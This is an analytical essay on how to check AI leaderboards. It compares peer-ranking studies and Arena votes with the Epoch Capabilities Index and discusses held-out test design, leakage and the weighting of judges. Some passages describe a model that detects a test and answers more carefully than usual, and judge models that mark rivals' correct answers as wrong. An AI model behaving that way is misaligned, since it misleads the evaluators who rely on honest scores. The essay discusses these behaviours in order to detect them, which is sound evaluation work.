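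The evaluator should also check the margin of error before accusing anyone of gaming the leaderboard. On 100 tasks, the 6-point gap between A and C is smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, so A may be as capable as C. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rates, the standard error would fall to about 2 percentage points, and the gap would be hard to explain by chance.

### PeerRank's two checks

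Margalit and colleagues ran this kind of check on the 12 models in PeerRank. They took 264 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and had each model pick an answer and justify it in two or three sentences. The models then scored each other's answers, with the order shuffled and the model names removed. They did the same with 611 medium and hard problems from GSM8K, a set of school math problems with numerical answers.

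| Scores compared with accuracy | Correlation of scores (Pearson) | Correlation of ranks (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| Peer scores, TruthfulQA | 0.904 | 0.881 |
| Peer scores, GSM8K | 0.873 | 0.763 |
| Models' scores for themselves, TruthfulQA | 0.538 | – |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the scores themselves follow a straight line. A typical model's rank by votes was 1.7 places away from its rank by accuracy on TruthfulQA and 2.4 places away on GSM8K, compared with nearly five for a random order. The weaker result on GSM8K is partly a ceiling effect. Even on the hard problems, models that reason at length failed only 6% of the time and the others 8%, which leaves little difference in accuracy to rank them by.

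Margalit and colleagues conclude that models judge their peers much better than themselves. Their comparison exaggerates the difference, because a peer score averages 11 judges while a self-score comes from one. Stronger models were also stricter judges in the main PeerRank run, with a correlation of −0.755 between a model's peer score and the average score it gave to others. This strictness lowers strong models' self-scores relative to those of weaker models, so self-scores would track accuracy poorly even if no model favoured itself. The estimates are also imprecise because the study included only twelve models. The 95% interval for the correlation with TruthfulQA accuracy is roughly 0.69 to 0.97 for peer scores and −0.05 to 0.85 for self-scores.

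The checks are still good evidence that a panel of models can tell right answers from wrong ones on questions like these. It is less clear whether this holds for PeerRank's own 420 questions. Both tests cover facts and reasoning, where the judges disagreed least, but neither covers current events, where they disagreed most. Both tests have also been public since 2021, so their answers may be in the judges' training data. A judge that has memorized them will seem better at recognizing right answers than it would on new questions.

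The judges also had no incentive to give false scores, so we can't infer from the 0.904 correlation what would happen if their developers had trained them to finish first.

### When peers agree with people but not with the answer key

Gao and colleagues compared three rankings of the same six models: by accuracy on a test, by how the models ranked each other's answers to that test, and by people's votes in the closest Arena category. The table shows how well the first two matched the votes.

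| Test | Accuracy and Arena | Peer ranking and Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| C-Eval (Chinese-language exams) | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 0.93 | 0.92 |

Gao and colleagues count this as a success for peer ranking, since their goal was to match human preferences. As evidence about capability it is ambiguous, because peers and people may both value a clear explanation that an answer key ignores, or both may be misled by the same polish. The models were three versions of GPT-4o and three of Claude, which have similar accuracy on easy tests, so the accuracy order may be mostly noise. With only six models, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.32 runs from −0.66 to 0.90.

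### Current rankings against the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a broader measure that combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. The scale fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and harder benchmarks provide more information about strong models. The index excludes Elo-style leaderboards because it needs scores between 0 and 1, so any agreement between it and an arena ranking doesn't come from shared votes.

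Agent Island does well by this standard. Of the models in Murphy's ranking with at least 100 games, 21 have a clear match in the index data that Epoch AI used on September 1, 2026, and the rank correlation between the game and the index for those models is 0.84. On average, OpenAI's five models rank no higher in the game than in the index, so votes from OpenAI jurors don't seem to have lifted them much as a group.

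The comparison uses Arena's text ranking of November 22, 2026, which orders 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Among 29 models released since August 2025, its rank correlation with the index is 0.83. These 29 come from Arena's top 15 and its list of models without cost data, so some important models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, are missing. Where Arena lists two versions of a model, the comparison uses the one that reasons longer.

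Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so both rankings agree with the index at least as well as benchmarks usually agree with each other. This comparison slightly favors the rankings, because an index that merges many tests contains less noise than any single test.

The correlation with Arena falls to 0.74 among the 12 of the 29 models with the highest index scores, which are the models readers care about most. Individual models can rank much higher or lower on the index than on Arena.

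| Model | Epoch index (90% interval) | Arena rank (of 427) | Agent Island rank (of 49) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | 6 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 108 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 47 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 (145.2–148.3) | 76 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 142.4 (139.1–144.2) | 84 | – |
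| GPT-4.5 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | 96 | – |

GPT-5.2 ranks below GPT-4.5 on Arena but scores nearly 16 points higher on the index. The best models' index scores have risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that gap is more than a year of progress. Arena's visitors also barely distinguish Fable 5 from Opus 4.6. The two models are one Arena point apart, which means a win rate of 50.1%. On the index, they are 7.5 points apart and their intervals don't overlap. Arena describes its text ranking as a measure of "everyday chat", and many everyday questions may be too easy to show the difference.

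On average, OpenAI's seven models in the comparison rank four places lower on Arena than in the index. Visitors may dislike how these models write, or OpenAI may have tuned them more for benchmarks. We can't tell which from the index, because developers can optimise for benchmarks too. Epoch AI acknowledges this and says some evidence suggests that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively. Epoch AI also uses scores that developers report themselves, which may be cherry-picked, and reduces this risk by including results from its own tests and independent leaderboards.

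In Peer Arena's games with hidden names, excluding self-votes, Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked above GPT-5.1, which ranked above GPT-5.2. The index ranks the three in the opposite order. This is only weak evidence, since three models would come out reversed by chance one time in six, but it gives no reason to treat Peer Arena's ratings as a measure of capability.

### Keeping the tasks held out

Most of the tests used in such comparisons are public, so developers can train on them. Evaluators can keep tasks unseen in several ways.

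With a private set, the evaluator publishes a few example tasks and keeps the rest secret. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists ITBench-AA, a test of diagnosing faults in computer systems that has 59 scenarios, some public and some private. Scores on a set this small are imprecise. If a model solves half of the scenarios, the 95% confidence interval extends about 13 percentage points either side of its score.

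An evaluator can write fresh tasks from events that happened after the models were trained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws before, OpenAI built a new version from flaws of the previous three months. Tasks stop being fresh when the next model trains on newer data, so the evaluator has to keep writing new ones. A new set may be harder than the last, so the evaluator has to run old and new models on the same set to compare them.

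In a simulated robotics test, Artificial Analysis (2026) lets each model practise a task for five episodes and keep only its own notes and code. It then scores the model on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Because every model practises during the test, a developer gains less from having its model practise in advance.

Running a closed model normally means sending the questions to the company that made it, so a private test set stays private only until its first use. A sealed run avoids this by running the model in an environment that keeps both the questions and the answers from its developer. Afterwards, the evaluator can retire the tasks and publish them so that outsiders can check the answer key for mistakes.

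*Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes PeerBench, which would combine several of these in a test governed by a community instead of one company. It would use supervised, sealed runs, a bank of tasks that contributors keep renewing, and delayed publication. Spreading the work makes it harder for one company to control the test, but every contributor knows some of the answers. If 50 people supply equal shares and one of them works with a developer, 2% of the test has leaked. Ignoring a contributor's tasks when scoring a model they have a stake in would help, provided that contributors declare their interests.

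### How a held-out test fails

The damage from a leak is simple to estimate. If a model would honestly solve a share $p$ of the tasks and has memorised the answers to a share $f$, its expected score is

$$f + (1-f)\,p$$

If 10% of the tasks leak, a model that would have solved 50% of them scores 55% if it solves all the leaked ones, enough to pass several close rivals. An evaluator can look for leaks by comparing results on old and new tasks. If most models score 3 points lower on the new tasks and one scores 12 points lower, a leak probably raised that model's score on the old ones.

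Even if a test's questions stay secret, every score reveals some information about the answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 100 sets of random answers. About half will score slightly above 50%, and reversing every answer in the others puts those above 50% too. Taking the majority answer for each question then gets about 64% right, without anyone having read a question. With 500 sets, this rises to about 79%. A developer who tests many versions of a real model can fit it to the answers in the same way, though more slowly and perhaps without meaning to. Limiting submissions and rounding the published scores both help.

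A model might also detect that it is being tested and produce more careful answers than usual, or a company might give more computing power to requests from an evaluator's account. Keeping the questions secret prevents neither. The evaluator can make the tasks look like ordinary requests and send them from accounts the company doesn't recognise, but this can't be combined with a sealed run that the company has agreed to.

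Finally, the tasks can be sound but too narrow. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads by passing 10.8% of attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon, which is second on Arena, passes 3.2%. For the five models that appear both there and in Arena's top 15, the rank correlation is −0.4. With only five models, a correlation at least that negative arises by chance 26% of the time, so this result doesn't show that Arena has its ranking backwards. Tax work is also only one job, and Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category but 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. An audit based on one kind of task will therefore flag some models that are merely good at something else.

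### What answer keys miss

The best argument for votes is that exams don't resemble the way people use chatbots. Singh and colleagues, though critical of Arena, write that academic multiple-choice tests have failed to reflect open-ended use. Visitors to an arena can bring new questions every day, including ones about uses the models' makers never thought of, whereas a held-out test contains only the questions its writers thought worth asking.

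Better tasks can answer part of this objection. The computer scientist Dawn Song announced a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam in a statement quoted in *AI #172*. It turns projects that experts have already completed into objectively graded tasks. More than 300 experts helped build it, and it covers 55 occupations. Doing well on such tasks is better evidence of usefulness than passing an exam. But the benchmark only includes projects with checkable results, which excludes much of what people value in an assistant, such as a tactful reply or a story worth reading.

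When a task has no answer key, evaluators tend to go back to using judges. In Artificial Analysis' suite, one coding test ranks generated videos by the pairwise choices of Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-4.1 grades the answers to a set of health conversations. These tests may be useful, but they can have the same family bias and shared mistakes as a peer ranking. To check votes, an evaluator should rely mainly on tasks scored by a program or against a known answer.

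A model that ranks high by votes and lower by tasks may therefore be charming, deceptive or simply better at things the tasks leave out. Reading a sample of its battles can separate these explanations. The evaluator picks battles in which facts decide which answer is right and calculates

$$P(\text{model wins} \mid \text{its answer is wrong and the other is right})$$

If this is 40% for most models and 60% for one, that model is winning votes with answers that contain mistakes. The Berkeley students needed roughly four minutes per battle. At that rate, checking 500 battles would take about 33 hours, which is feasible for a company of Arena's size.

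### Weighting judges and auditing ranks

In a peer ranking, held-out tasks can also test the judges. The evaluator mixes in questions with known answers and records how often each judge prefers the right one. If judges make their mistakes independently, the best weight for a judge with accuracy $p$ is

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Judges that are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time get weights of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41, so the first outvotes the other two together. A judge that is right half the time gets no weight. A bloc whose members vote for each other can't raise these weights, as it could if they were based on agreement or on the judges' own ranks.

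The gain in accuracy may be small, though, if the judges share as many mistakes as Kohli's panel did. Known answers are probably more useful for catching dishonest judges, because they supply the ground truth required by the manipulation test from Stelmakh and colleagues.

For example, the evaluator can look at questions that both a judge's closest rival and a more distant competitor answered correctly. Suppose the judge marks 25 of 100 correct answers from the rival as wrong, but only 10 of 100 from the competitor. The difference is nearly three standard errors, and since both models answered the same questions, gaps in the judge's knowledge are unlikely to explain it. The known-answer questions must look like the others, or a strategic judge will grade accurately on those and cheat on the rest.

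Visitors to a public arena write the prompts, so the operator can't easily plant questions with known answers. The operator can instead check the ranking by running a held-out test on every model that enters the top ten and publishing the result next to the Arena score. Merging the two scores would give developers a reason to tune for the test as well, and readers could no longer see that a model had come first in one and 108th in the other.
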